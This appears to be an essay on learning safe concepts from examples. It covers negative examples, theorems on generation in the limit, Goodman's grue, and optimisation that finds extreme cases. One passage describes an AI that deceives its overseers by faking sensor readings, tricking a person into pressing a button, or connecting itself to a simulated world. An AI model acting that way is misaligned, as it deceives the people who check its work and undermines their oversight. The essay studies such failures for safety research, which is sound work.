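Real hazards are often related, though, and a learner that favors short rules will choose one general exception over a long list. Suppose, for illustration, that each separate exception takes 10 bits, "no biological toxins" takes 15, and "nothing that harms the person who eats it" takes 40. After botulinum toxin and ricin, two separate exceptions would take 20 bits, so the learner switches to "no biological toxins". That covers many poisons it has never been shown, but not iodine-131. Adding an exception for iodine-131 brings the total to 25 bits, and another for broken glass brings it to 35. A fifth hazard, say arsenic, would bring the list to 45 bits, so the general condition is now shorter. The count of d is therefore a worst case, and a learner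 with a good vocabulary can do much better. But it needs a short description of harm to people before it starts, and until it adopts the general condition, it accepts some burritos that would hurt someone.

### Moving the work to the positive examples

Conservative concepts are meant to save users from writing this list. A conservative learner accepts only things that resemble the positive examples in every respect it can describe. None of the five example burritos contains botulinum toxin, ricin or iodine-131, so the learner rejects burritos that contain any of them, without a separate negative example for each.

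Choosing the narrowest category that fits can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a thing belongs to a category when each of its measurements falls within a certain range. A learner that always chooses the narrowest ranges needs only two positive examples, one with every measurement at its lower limit and one with every measurement at its upper limit. A learner that chooses the broadest ranges it can needs a negative example for each limit, because it can exclude any one negative example by moving a single limit. With twenty measurements, the second learner needs forty negative examples, while the first still needs only two positive ones.

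In return, the positive examples have to be much better chosen. They must share every relevant feature and differ in all the irrelevant ones, or the learner will treat accidental similarities as requirements. If 100 irrelevant features each appear in half of all burritos, independently of one another, then five random burritos will all agree on any given feature with probability 1/16, so about six of the 100 will look like requirements. With ten burritos, the expected number falls to 0.2. Doubling the number of irrelevant features therefore requires only about one more burrito, whereas doubling the number of unrelated hazards doubles the number of negative examples needed.

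Rare features are harder to learn. If one burrito in a hundred contains fish, the learner has to see 69 random burritos to have an even chance of seeing one with fish. Until it does, it rejects both fish and ricin because no burrito so far has contained either, and it can't tell from positive examples alone which of the two is harmless.

The examples also have to be free of flaws that the users haven't noticed. If a glazed dish has leached lead into all five burritos, a narrow rule will allow lead and may require it. A single wrong label can also make a category impossible to learn. Li and colleagues describe a category that includes everything in a domain except one item. If even one of the items shown as members may be a mistake, no learner can find the exception, because the examples could include every item in the domain, whichever one is the exception.

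They contrast this with a learner that sees pairs of items with different labels but isn't told which item in each pair is the member. Every correct pair contains the exception, so the learner can find it by looking for the item the pairs share. This works even if finitely many pairs are wrong.

### Near misses and remote negatives

A negative example is most useful when it eliminates rules that fit the positive examples. Five rules from the number game fit all seven labels: all odd numbers, all primes, odd numbers from 3 to 19, primes from 3 to 19, and only the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19. The table shows which of these rules different "no" answers would eliminate.

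| Number answered "no" | Rules refuted |
|---|---|
| 4, 14 or 28 | None |
| 51 | All odd numbers |
| 23 | All odd numbers; all primes |
| 9 | All odd numbers; odd numbers from 3 to 19 |
| 7 | All except the bare list |

The three negative examples in Yudkowsky's game are all even, and once the learner knows that 4 is excluded, the other two add very little. Two near misses, 9 and 23, would have been far more informative, since together they leave only "primes from 3 to 19" and the bare list as candidates. Both are needed, because 9 tests whether members have to be prime and 23 tests whether they have to lie in that range.

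Li and colleagues mention recent work in learning theory that defines a contrastive example as a pair of nearby points with different labels, so the learner knows that the boundary passes between them. The negative point in such a pair is a near miss. Near misses are just as useful for learning the category "dangerous", where they are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

By this logic, a remote negative, one that has little in common with the positive examples, eliminates only a few very broad rules and does no harm. But people often draw a further conclusion from it.

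### How people read a remote negative

*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 175 psychology students in Leuven read about supposed discoveries, for example that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain. Sometimes they also read that Metallica's music does not, and sometimes that the sound of a falling rock does not. They then typed a rule that would explain the facts and judged how likely other sounds were to have the same effect.

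When the students had read only about Mozart, they gave an average chance of 35 percent that the property would extend to a different branch of the same category, such as the rock band Nirvana. Also reading about the falling rock, a negative example, made them generalise more widely, raising the average to 54 percent.

The rules students typed help explain why. The falling rock ruled out "all sounds", and students almost stopped proposing rules that broad. But they also moved from narrow rules, such as "classical music", towards "all music", the broadest rule the rock did not exclude. Students who proposed the whole category put the chance that items like Nirvana belonged at 73 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for those who proposed a narrower branch. The near miss, Metallica, ruled out both "all sounds" and "all music", and proposals of either kind became very rare. It did not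 make students more confident about Bach, but they were already so confident about items of that kind that an increase would have been hard to detect.

The second experiment repeated the test with 79 students and only animals. Students were more willing to extend a property from dogs to donkeys when they also learned that magpies lack it. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.55), partly because the students were already fairly willing to generalise to the whole category. Rules covering the whole category, such as "mammals", outnumbered narrower ones by about two to one without the negative example and by six to one with it.

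Voorspoels and colleagues attribute the shift to people's assumptions about how the example was chosen. If somebody picks a sound at random and tests it, a negative result only eliminates the rules that admit that sound, without favoring any of the remaining rules. If somebody picks at random from the sounds that lack the property, the size principle runs in reverse and favors broader rules. In a world of n things, a rule that admits |h| of them leaves n − |h| non-members, so the chance of drawing any particular non-member is 1/(n − |h|), which is greater for broader rules. If a helpful person picks a falling rock as the negative example, the listener can also draw on that person's reasons for choosing it. Someone who wanted to convey "classical music" would have chosen Metallica instead, so the rock suggests a broader category.

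Their model quantifies these assumptions for an imaginary world of 100 sounds, of which 50 are music and 10 are classical. The table gives the probability of each rule in percent. The last row gives the total probability of the rules that include Nirvana.

| Rule | Mozart only | Falling rock, tested at random | Falling rock, random non-member | Falling rock, helpful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
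| Mozart's music | 13 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Classical music | 38 | 43 | 32 | 24 |
| All music | 38 | 43 | 58 | 70 |
| All sounds | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance for Nirvana | 50 | 43 | 58 | 70 |

The third experiment tested this explanation with 200 online workers in the United States. One group learned that people in an earlier study had judged the negative example helpful. The other group drew it from 49 face-down cards on the screen, all of which would have shown the same fact. The first group generalised 0.41 standard deviations more widely after the remote negative. The difference in the second group was 0.07 standard deviations, and the evidence favoured no effect.

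Kalish and Lawson (2007), in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation*, found that adding a negative example to a positive one supported generalisation, and that younger children relied on negative examples more than older children and adults did. *Accentuate the negative*, a study of 98 children aged three to five, found that children generalised more often from samples that included negative evidence than from positive samples, but only if the experimenter had described the evidence as deliberately selected.

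Negative examples can also narrow people's guesses. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), 100 students saw 20 small birds with a made-up property, "plaxium blood". Half then saw five animals without it: a crow, a seagull, an eagle, a squirrel and a frog. These students were less willing than the others to extend the property to animals unlike the small birds. Three of the five negatives were larger birds, so they counted against "all birds", whereas a falling rock can't count against "all music" because it isn't music.

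The effect also depended on how students believed the birds had been chosen. The negative examples clearly narrowed the guesses of students who believed the researchers had sampled only small birds, because these students had no other information about the rest of the island's animals. Other students believed the researchers had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. To them, twenty small birds in a row already suggested that other animals lacked it, and the evidence that the negative examples changed their guesses was inconclusive.

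### Five things that are nothing like burritos

Yudkowsky's example includes five non-burritos, but he doesn't say what they are. Suppose the users choose a chair, a bicycle, a shoe, a brick and a cat. A learner that uses negative examples only to refute rules will discard a few very broad rules. It will keep the rule "anything burrito-shaped made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen", which poisoned burritos also satisfy.

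If the learner assumes that the five negative examples were drawn at random from non-members, they favour broad rules. In a world of 100 things, with a narrow rule that admits 10 and a broad one that admits 50, they favour the broad rule by (90/50)⁵, or about 19 to one. Five positive examples drawn at random from the category favour the narrow rule by 3,125 to one, so all ten examples together still favour it by about 165 to one. In a world of a million things, the same five negatives would have almost no effect, because nearly everything is a non-burrito under either rule.

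A learner that assumes its users chose their examples carefully is more likely to go wrong. It can reason, as the students did about the falling rock, that users who cared about poison would have shown it a poisoned burrito. It can also infer that the category must extend far beyond the five burritos, because the users thought they needed to rule out a chair. The users could prevent this by replacing the chair with a burrito that has just one thing wrong with it, but then they would again have to think of the hazards themselves.

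## Can a learner produce safe new instances without finding the exact boundary?

After seeing five burritos, making a sixth is easier than working out exactly which things are burritos. Gold proved that no learner can always name a category from positive examples alone, but a learner can produce a new member without naming the category. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and, for every n, "all integers from −n upward". No learner can always identify the right candidate in Gold's sense, and one that has seen only the number 5 can't tell which is right. It can still answer 6, because every candidate that includes 5 also includes 6, and it can keep going forever by naming a number larger than any it has seen.

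Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the word "closure" for the items that belong to every candidate still consistent with the examples. A new item from the closure must therefore belong to the category, whichever candidate is correct. They compare this to guessing a hidden convex shape from a few points inside it. Anything between the points must also be inside the shape, even though the points don't determine its outline.

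Often the closure contains nothing new. Suppose each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence of integers running upward, plus any finite set of stray integers. All the examples so far could be strays, so no other number belongs to every consistent candidate, and the learner has to risk a wrong guess. One method that works is to add the gap between the two largest examples to the larger one. The guesses may be wrong for a long time, but there are only finitely many strays, so eventually the two largest examples both come from the sequence, and every later guess is right.

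In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed Gold's set-up so that after each example the learner names one thing it has not yet seen, instead of guessing the category. The learner still gets no feedback. They proved that a single algorithm works for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. From some point on, all the algorithm's answers are new members of the category. Each candidate must have infinitely many members, so that new ones never run out. This excludes the bare list of examples as a candidate.

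### The algorithm on a list of five

At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates on the list and drops any that exclude an example. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies wholly inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. The algorithm then outputs the first unseen member of the last critical candidate.

Suppose the list is:

1. All whole numbers from 1 upward
2. Even numbers
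3. Multiples of 3
4. Multiples of 4
5. Multiples of 8

The correct answer is number 4, multiples of 4, and the adversary begins with 24, 48, 72, 96, 8 and 4.

| Step | Example | Consistent | Critical | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 48 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 3 | 72 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 4 | 96 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 5 | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 16 (right) |
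| 6 | 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 12 (right) |

At step 3, "multiples of 3" fits all the examples but isn't critical, because some multiples of 3 are odd. At step 4, the learner starts considering the correct candidate, "multiples of 4", but it isn't critical either, because it doesn't lie inside "multiples of 3". The example 8 then rules out "multiples of 3". The learner next answers from "multiples of 8", which is too narrow, but the answer is correct because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4. The example 4 rules out "multiples of 8", and every answer after that is a multiple of 4.

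The general proof works the same way. Only finitely many candidates come before the correct one in the list. Each of them either contains the whole correct category or lacks some member of it, and a candidate that lacks a member is ruled out once that member appears as an example. After all such candidates are ruled out, the correct candidate remains critical permanently. Any critical candidate later in the list must lie inside it, so the last critical candidate is either the correct category or a part of it.

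The learner can't tell which of its early answers are wrong. At step 4 it has seen four examples, all consistent with "even numbers", and its answer of 2 is wrong. At step 6 its answer is right, but "even numbers" still fits every example it has seen and will fit every later one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress that the learner can't know when it has reached the point after which its answers are valid.

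### Valid answers from a shrinking part of the category

The algorithm stays valid by moving to narrower candidates, and on some lists it never stops moving. Suppose the five candidates above are followed by an endless series of narrower ones: the first multiple of 4 together with all powers of 4, then the first two multiples of 4 together with all powers of 4, and so on. The correct answer is still "multiples of 4". The adversary shows the multiples in order, with enough powers of 4 in between to give the learner time to reach each new candidate. When the first k multiples have appeared, the last critical candidate consists of those k numbers and the powers of 4. The learner has already seen all k, so any new number it names must be a power of 4. Only nine of the 250,000 multiples of 4 up to a million are powers of 4.

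Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) note in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that on some lists the algorithm's answers make up a zero fraction of the category. They credit Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei with a later algorithm whose answers cover at least half of the category for every countable list. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, and those could make up the other half.

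Someone who wants one burrito may not care how many kinds the system could have made, but the kinds it can still make are not necessarily the ordinary ones. Which candidates the algorithm ends up using depends on what is on the list and in what order, and a candidate that covers few things can cover strange ones. The theorem guarantees a genuine burrito, but not the normal one that a conservative concept is supposed to lead to.

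Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could avoid invalid answers and also cover the whole category. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) addressed this question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Their learner produces a generator, a program with a range of possible outputs, instead of naming one item at a time. They proved that if identification is impossible for a list, no generator of a broad type can be both valid and complete on it. The type includes every program that writes its output one token at a time, as language models do.

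*On Characterizations for Language Generation*, a follow-up by the same researchers, removed the restriction to particular generators. Full coverage is possible exactly when the list meets Angluin's condition, so it is just as hard as naming the category. Generators that may leave out finitely many members need only a weaker condition, under which a narrower candidate may contain another's tell-tale set as long as it lacks only finitely many of the other's members. A list of "all whole numbers" and, for every n, "all whole numbers except n" meets the weaker condition but not Angluin's. Many simple lists meet neither, including the list of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. If the generator must eventually stop changing, as a finished product would, covering all but finitely many members becomes as hard as covering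 them all.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that when the learner also receives labelled non-members, valid and complete generation is possible for every countable list. The learner can use Gold's method to name the category and then produce anything in it. The 2024 algorithm already gives valid answers without negative examples, but adding them lets the learner stay valid without giving up most of the category. Kalavasis and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for giving language models human feedback after their initial training. However, Gold's method relies on every non-member eventually appearing with a label, and human feedback covers only a small share of the bad outputs a model could produce.

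### When some members are harmful

If a poisoned burrito is still a burrito, a learner that produces only genuine burritos can produce a poisoned one. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) deals with this by using two unknown categories, K, which the learner has to generate from, and H, which contains the harmful things. The safe set, K∖H, is everything in K that is not in H. An adversary picks K from one list and H from another, then shows the learner members of both, each labelled with the category it comes from. Anything in both categories will eventually appear under both labels.

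A positive label is therefore provisional. A burrito containing lead may first be labeled "burrito" and only a thousand examples later be labeled harmful. This undermines the 2024 algorithm, whose proof requires the correct candidate to be consistent with every example. If the learner treats the safe set as a candidate, the "burrito" label seems to refute it, because the safe set excludes that burrito.

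Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can always identify the safe set. In their construction, K is all the integers. The harmful set H starts as zero and the positive even numbers, so the safe set is the positive odd numbers and all the negative numbers. If the learner never guesses this set, it fails. Once it does, the adversary reveals that −1 is also harmful. When the learner corrects its guess, the adversary reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on. If this continues forever, every negative number is harmful and the safe set is only the positive odd numbers, but the learner has kept returning to guesses that are too large.

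Harmful examples don't help here, although labelled non-members helped a great deal in Gold's set-up. Anastasopoulos and colleagues say this is because some things may belong to neither K nor H, and these never get a label. But in their own construction, every integer gets a label. The learner still has no label that means "safe", so it has to find the boundary of "harmful" from harmful examples alone, which is Gold's original problem with a different category.

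For safe generation, the learner only has to name new members of the safe set from some point on. If the safe set is finite or empty, it must settle on a special symbol meaning that nothing is safe to produce. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that this is at least as hard as identification. Suppose a learner could always generate safely. A second learner could then have it generate from candidate A while treating candidate B as harmful. If it finds something in A that is not in B, then A does not lie inside B, and if it reports that nothing is safe, then A lies inside B. The second learner could use these comparisons to put narrower consistent candidates before the broader ones that contain them, then guess the first. This would seem to avoid the overly broad guesses that make identification hard.

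This proof has a gap because it assumes that the examples eventually eliminate every candidate narrower than the correct one. With infinitely many narrower candidates, that may never happen. For example, the candidates could be "all integers" and, for each n, "all integers from −n upward". The second learner always guesses "from the smallest number shown, upward", so it fails if "all integers" is correct. Which candidates lie inside which others is fixed by the list, and Gold's theorem holds even for learners that know all of these relations.

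Another of their arguments does not use this step and shows that safe generation is impossible in general, even for a learner that can check whether any candidate lies inside any other. In a simplified version, K is all the integers and the adversary first shows only 0, 1, 2 and so on as harmful. If this went on forever, every negative number would be safe, so the learner must eventually name one. The adversary then extends the harmful examples down to that number and waits for the learner to name a lower one. If this cycle repeats forever, every integer is harmful and the learner should have settled on "nothing safe", but it keeps naming new numbers.

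This example is hard because the learner must recognise when no safe numbers are left. Without that requirement, a learner could always name a number below every harmful one it had been shown, and it would succeed whenever there were infinitely many safe numbers. Anastasopoulos and colleagues meant their comparison with identification to cover such learners too, so the gap in the proof leaves open whether the comparison holds for them.

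The same paper identifies three cases in which safe generation is possible:

- **Infinitely many safe members are guaranteed.** Every candidate for K has infinitely many members outside every candidate for H. The learner takes the last critical candidate for K and the first consistent candidate for H. Eventually the one lies inside K and the other contains all of H, so whatever is in the first but not the second is safe.
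- **Both categories can be identified, and the learner can check whether one candidate lies inside another.** Neither ability is enough alone. Even with complete descriptions of K and H, no program can always work out whether K has any members outside H, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops.
- **Only finitely many members of K are harmful.** Sooner or later all of them appear as examples, and the learner never repeats an example.

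In the first case the learner takes a narrow view of what it may make and a broad view of what is harmful. Without the guarantee, this caution can leave it with nothing to make. Suppose all the burritos shown contain beans, and one of the harmful examples is a contaminated bean burrito. The narrow view of burritos might be "bean burritos" and the broad view of harm "anything containing beans". The learner would then report that no safe burrito exists, although most bean burritos are harmless. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that, in practice, an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable.

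### What ten examples can guarantee

The 2024 theorem holds for any order of examples, even the worst. Its other assumptions are harder to meet. The correct category has to be on the learner's list of candidates, and the learner must be able to test whether any given thing belongs to any given candidate. If no candidate excludes a poison that nobody has thought of, the guarantee doesn't cover that poison. Every member of the category must also eventually appear as an example. Because the theorem gives the learner unlimited time, all of its answers may still be invalid after ten examples.

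The impossibility results show only that, for any learner, some list and some order of examples will make it fail, so they don't rule out success with five ordinary burritos from an ordinary kitchen.

Random examples give a better guarantee, but it still doesn't specify the chance of an invalid answer after ten examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this chance can fall exponentially with the number of examples, for every countable list of possible categories. How soon the decline begins depends on the distribution the examples come from, which the learner doesn't know. Anastasopoulos and colleagues mention a finding that the number of examples needed may exceed any bound a computer could calculate, even for simple classes of formal languages.

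When the list of candidate categories is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number of examples that is always enough for the learner to start producing valid new instances. Some groups of candidates have only finitely many members in common, and the number is one more than the largest such overlap. For example, if the list has two candidates that share exactly 1,000 members, then 1,001 different examples rule out at least one of them, and the learner can produce valid instances from then on. No such number exists for naming the category, even when the list has only two candidates.

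A learner can make far fewer mistakes than the number of examples it needs. With those same two candidates, it can name shared members until it has seen them all. Only then does it have to guess, and the next example shows which candidate is correct, so it makes at most one mistake. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) extends this to any finite list of candidates. With N candidates, its algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine mistakes for a list of 1,000.

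The algorithm gives each of the N candidates a weight of 1. It names the unseen item for which the candidates that include it have the greatest combined weight. When the next example arrives, the algorithm drops the candidates that exclude the example, then doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that excludes its last answer. The candidates that include the example had no more combined weight than those that include the answer, so doubling adds no more weight than dropping removes, and the total never rises above N. Each mistake doubles the weight of the correct candidate, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

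Some lists force that many mistakes at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues describe lists on which each example splits the remaining candidates into two halves that share no unseen members. The adversary then continues with a half that the learner's answer doesn't fit. With 2,048 candidates, the learner's first eleven answers can all be wrong, including the one it gives after ten examples.

If the correct candidate is number i on an infinite list, the algorithm makes at most about 3 log₂ i + 0.7 mistakes, or roughly 30 for the thousandth candidate. But its last mistake may come later. On some lists, any learner that keeps to the best known guarantees for when its mistakes end must make a number of mistakes proportional to i, or around 1,000 for the thousandth candidate. A low total is also only somewhat reassuring when a single mistake could result in a poisoned burrito.

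These learners all choose which new member to produce, but users often want a particular kind. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a version in which the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner has to complete it. In their example, two candidates agree on every string beginning with "a", but among strings beginning with "b", one admits only odd lengths and the other only even lengths. A million examples that begin with "a" don't help the learner complete a string that begins with "b". The learner will eventually be able to do so, because the adversary must at some point show a string beginning with "b", but no fixed number of examples is enough. Similarly, a learner can't work out how to make a safe fish burrito from five thousand bean burritos if the remaining candidates differ only on fish.

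## Why does the simplest rule let in dangerous cases?

A learner can get every label right and still learn a rule that admits poisoned burritos. This can happen for several reasons, and fixing one leaves the others in place. The learner may lack the words to describe danger. Its rule may describe what its sensors register instead of the food itself. Or the system may search so thoroughly among the things the rule admits that it finds the few bad ones.

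### Short in whose words?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour, "grue", to show that a rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) defines a thing as grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the emeralds not observed before that date.

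In our words, "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. A learner whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" has the same definition as "grue" with the colours exchanged, has to define green as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen". For this learner, green is more complicated. If the longer definition adds 12 bits, a learner with our words starts out 4,096 times as confident in the green rule as in the grue rule, and a learner with the other words starts out with the opposite odds. Examining more emeralds before the date doesn't change either learner's odds, because both rules predict the same results.

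The same trick works for burritos if we set the date to when the machine starts cooking. "Safe if a person made it, poisoned if the machine did" fits all five example burritos, because people made them. The rule is absurd, but it is long only because of the words we chose. Scorzato describes a more general trick, in which someone defines a new symbol, Ξ, so that any theory, however contrived, can be written as "Ξ = 0".

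With enough data, the choice of vocabulary matters less, because a learner can define a missing word once and then reuse it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer can still get the product xy by defining it once, as (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y)/2. But with only a few examples, such as five burritos, needing the extra definition can still decide the outcome. *Law without law* (2017) discusses a grue-like test whose answer flips after a very large number of observations, and resolves the puzzle by noting that its theorem about prediction applies only with enough observations.

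"Safe to eat" is a short description for a person. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people find green things alike because recognising them was useful to our ancestors, and the same is presumably true of edible things. To express "safe to eat", a learner that describes everything as atoms and positions would have to spell out how a human body works and what each substance does to it. It could still express "no arsenic" briefly, because arsenic is a single kind of atom.

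In the earlier illustration, a separate exception for each hazard took 10 bits and a general condition against harm took 40, so the learner adopted the general condition at the fifth hazard. If the general condition took a million bits instead, the learner would keep listing hazards individually until it had seen 100,000.

Language models have a much better vocabulary than this, because their training begins with a vast amount of human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that they have to understand concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection could not make humans care about reproductive fitness in this way, because humans had no concept of it until recently. Researchers often find recognisable human concepts inside current models, though Carlsmith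 warns of serious selection effects in this evidence.

This is a good answer to the problem of length, but it doesn't show that the learner will use the words it has. "Burrito" is still shorter than "burrito that is safe to eat", so without a poisoned burrito as a negative example, a learner looking for the shortest consistent rule will leave out the extra 40 bits, however well it understands the phrase. The size principle could offset those 40 bits if the five positive examples were random draws from the category, but only if the condition shrank the category by a factor of more than 256, since a factor of 256 saves 8 bits per example, or 40 in total.

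Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it, and that good behaviour in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones. He finds the results so far fairly encouraging, because current models' good behaviour has carried over reasonably well to situations somewhat unlike their training.

Philosophers have no widely accepted solution to Goodman's riddle. Scorzato proposes counting a description as simple only if it uses quantities that someone can measure directly, with a central value and a margin of error. Ξ generally fails this test. For a machine, though, the most directly measurable quantities may be its own sensor readings, and a rule about those has a different weakness.

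### A sandwich, a photograph and a simulation

A rule about photographs can't separate a safe burrito from a poisoned one that looks the same, no matter how many photographs the learner sees or how well it chooses the terms for describing them. This is why Yudkowsky wanted a rule about the burritos themselves. A complete scan of every atom would record the poison, but a list of atoms is the description least suited to identifying it.

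Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system meant to put a sandwich in a room. Its training data come from a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. The data fit the intended goal, but also fit the goal of producing the same data by other means. Taylor and colleagues compare three states of the world.

| State | What the system has done | Readings now | Readings after it moves the camera |
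|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a real sandwich in the room | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| B | Put a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button | Sandwich | A sheet of paper |
| C | Unplugged the camera and scale and connected itself to a simulated world | Sandwich | Sandwich |

Better sensors would make state B harder to achieve, but Taylor and colleagues doubt this will keep working as systems become more capable. They propose comparing states of the world instead. The system starts from a goal state, G, that certainly contains a sandwich, for example because it watched a person put one there. A function φ summarises every state as a short list of numbers, and a state scores higher the closer its list is to the list for G.

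The result then depends on how φ summarizes a state. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing φ so that the summary makes future observations easy to predict, including those that would follow from different actions. States A and B look the same now but differ once the camera moves, so their summaries should differ too. The real sandwich then scores higher than the photograph.

This version fails on state C because the simulation can supply the right observations whatever the system does next. Taylor and colleagues therefore look at the moment just before the system is fully inside the simulation, when it could perhaps still leave and find no sandwich on the table. The summary of that earlier state should be far from A's. If φ can change only slowly, C's summary must stay close to the earlier one, and therefore far from A's. For instance, if the earlier summary is 10 units from A's and φ can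 move at most 1 unit per step, C's is at least 9 units from A's.

This argument depends on the change being abrupt. A system that gave up its ways out of the simulation one by one, over ten steps, could make the same total change without a large jump. Taylor and colleagues propose the idea as a research direction that still needs formal work and experiments. They also see no clear reason for a system to build a virtual world when making a sandwich is probably easier, but they think it is more likely to build one if the task is very difficult.

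The method works for a poisoned burrito only if some later observation would reveal the poison, such as a laboratory test or a diner falling ill that evening. Lead can take years to cause symptoms, so the system might never observe its effects. A summary designed to predict observations could then leave out the lead without predicting them any worse.

### Why a search finds the extremes

Even if the learner has the right words and a rule about actual food, the rule still admits many different burritos, and the system has to choose one. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* stresses that this is more dangerous than ordinary ambiguity would suggest. A random choice from a broad category might occasionally produce something odd, but a search for the highest-scoring member systematically produces extremes. In the smiling-faces case, a system that maximizes the number of smiles will make each one as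 small as it can.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. He compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a world with limited resources. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes.

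One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being matter equally, and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. If the site starts with 5 of each, the total value is 20. If the system then maximises only revenue and engagement, it raises each of them to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero. The measured total, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total of all four drops from 20 to 14.1.

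Driving a neglected attribute to its minimum doesn't always make things worse overall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, where a system that maximises only happiness ends up with a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. Neth concludes that harm is certain in the long run if some neglected attribute is now above its minimum and letting it fall to that minimum would leave things worse than they are now, however much everything else improved. Food safety meets this condition, because having no burrito is better than eating the most poisonous burrito possible.

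*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises another doubt about Russell's argument, which may not apply if the objective only requires variables to take plausible values, rather than be as large or small as possible. That favours asking for one ordinary burrito over as many as possible. But the system still has to choose among the burritos that qualify, and if it chooses by cost, it is optimising again.

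### Ten dangerous designs in a million

Suppose that 1,000,000 burrito designs satisfy the learned rule, and that 10 of them are dangerous and also the cheapest, perhaps because they leave out refrigeration. A system that picks a design at random will pick a dangerous one about once in 100,000 times, but a system that picks the cheapest design will pick a dangerous one every time.

Between these extremes, the risk depends on how many designs the system compares. The table shows what happens if it draws some designs at random and makes the cheapest one.

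| Designs compared | Chance that the cheapest is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The rule is the same in every row, and 99.999 percent of the designs it admits are safe, so average accuracy doesn't measure safety here. Random testing could also mislead, because testers would have to try about 67,000 designs to have an even chance of finding a dangerous one. The risk comes from the link between danger and low cost. If the two were unrelated, the cheapest design would be no more likely to be dangerous than any other.

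People can forbid the ten dangerous designs once they discover them, but that helps only if the next easiest design is safe. Arbital gives the example of a machine that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace. When its users forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to move the water.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error about a single outcome can be enough to cause harm. In its example, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The system gives the first three the same values but values the crash at 1. If it fully optimises its own values, it will cause the crash. With twenty switches there would be 1,048,576 outcomes, so a system could value more than 99.9999 percent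 of them correctly and still choose the worst.

They prove that this can happen in any finite world where people value some outcomes more than others but consider none perfect. If the training process allows even one outcome to have the wrong value, it allows a system that will bring about the worst outcome. If people consider some outcomes perfect, a system certain to cause the worst one must also undervalue every perfect outcome. This requirement is less reassuring for burritos than it sounds, because a yes-or-no rule may treat a million designs as equally good. If the system then chooses among them by cost, it doesn't matter that most are safe.

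Cross and colleagues prove only that such systems can exist, and they expect that most natural errors would be milder when training is accurate. To estimate how likely a catastrophic error is, they would need to know which errors training tends to produce. Assuming a general preference for simple functions wouldn't be enough because, as in Goodman's problem, the choice of language for measuring simplicity can make any particular function as probable or improbable as we like.

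### What happens in image classifiers

Researchers have studied this kind of failure most thoroughly in image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. One reader of Arbital suggested that training on such pictures might teach classifiers more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues were less hopeful. They wrote that people would have to label many strange pictures correctly, and that classifiers trained on many adversarial examples could still be fooled by others.

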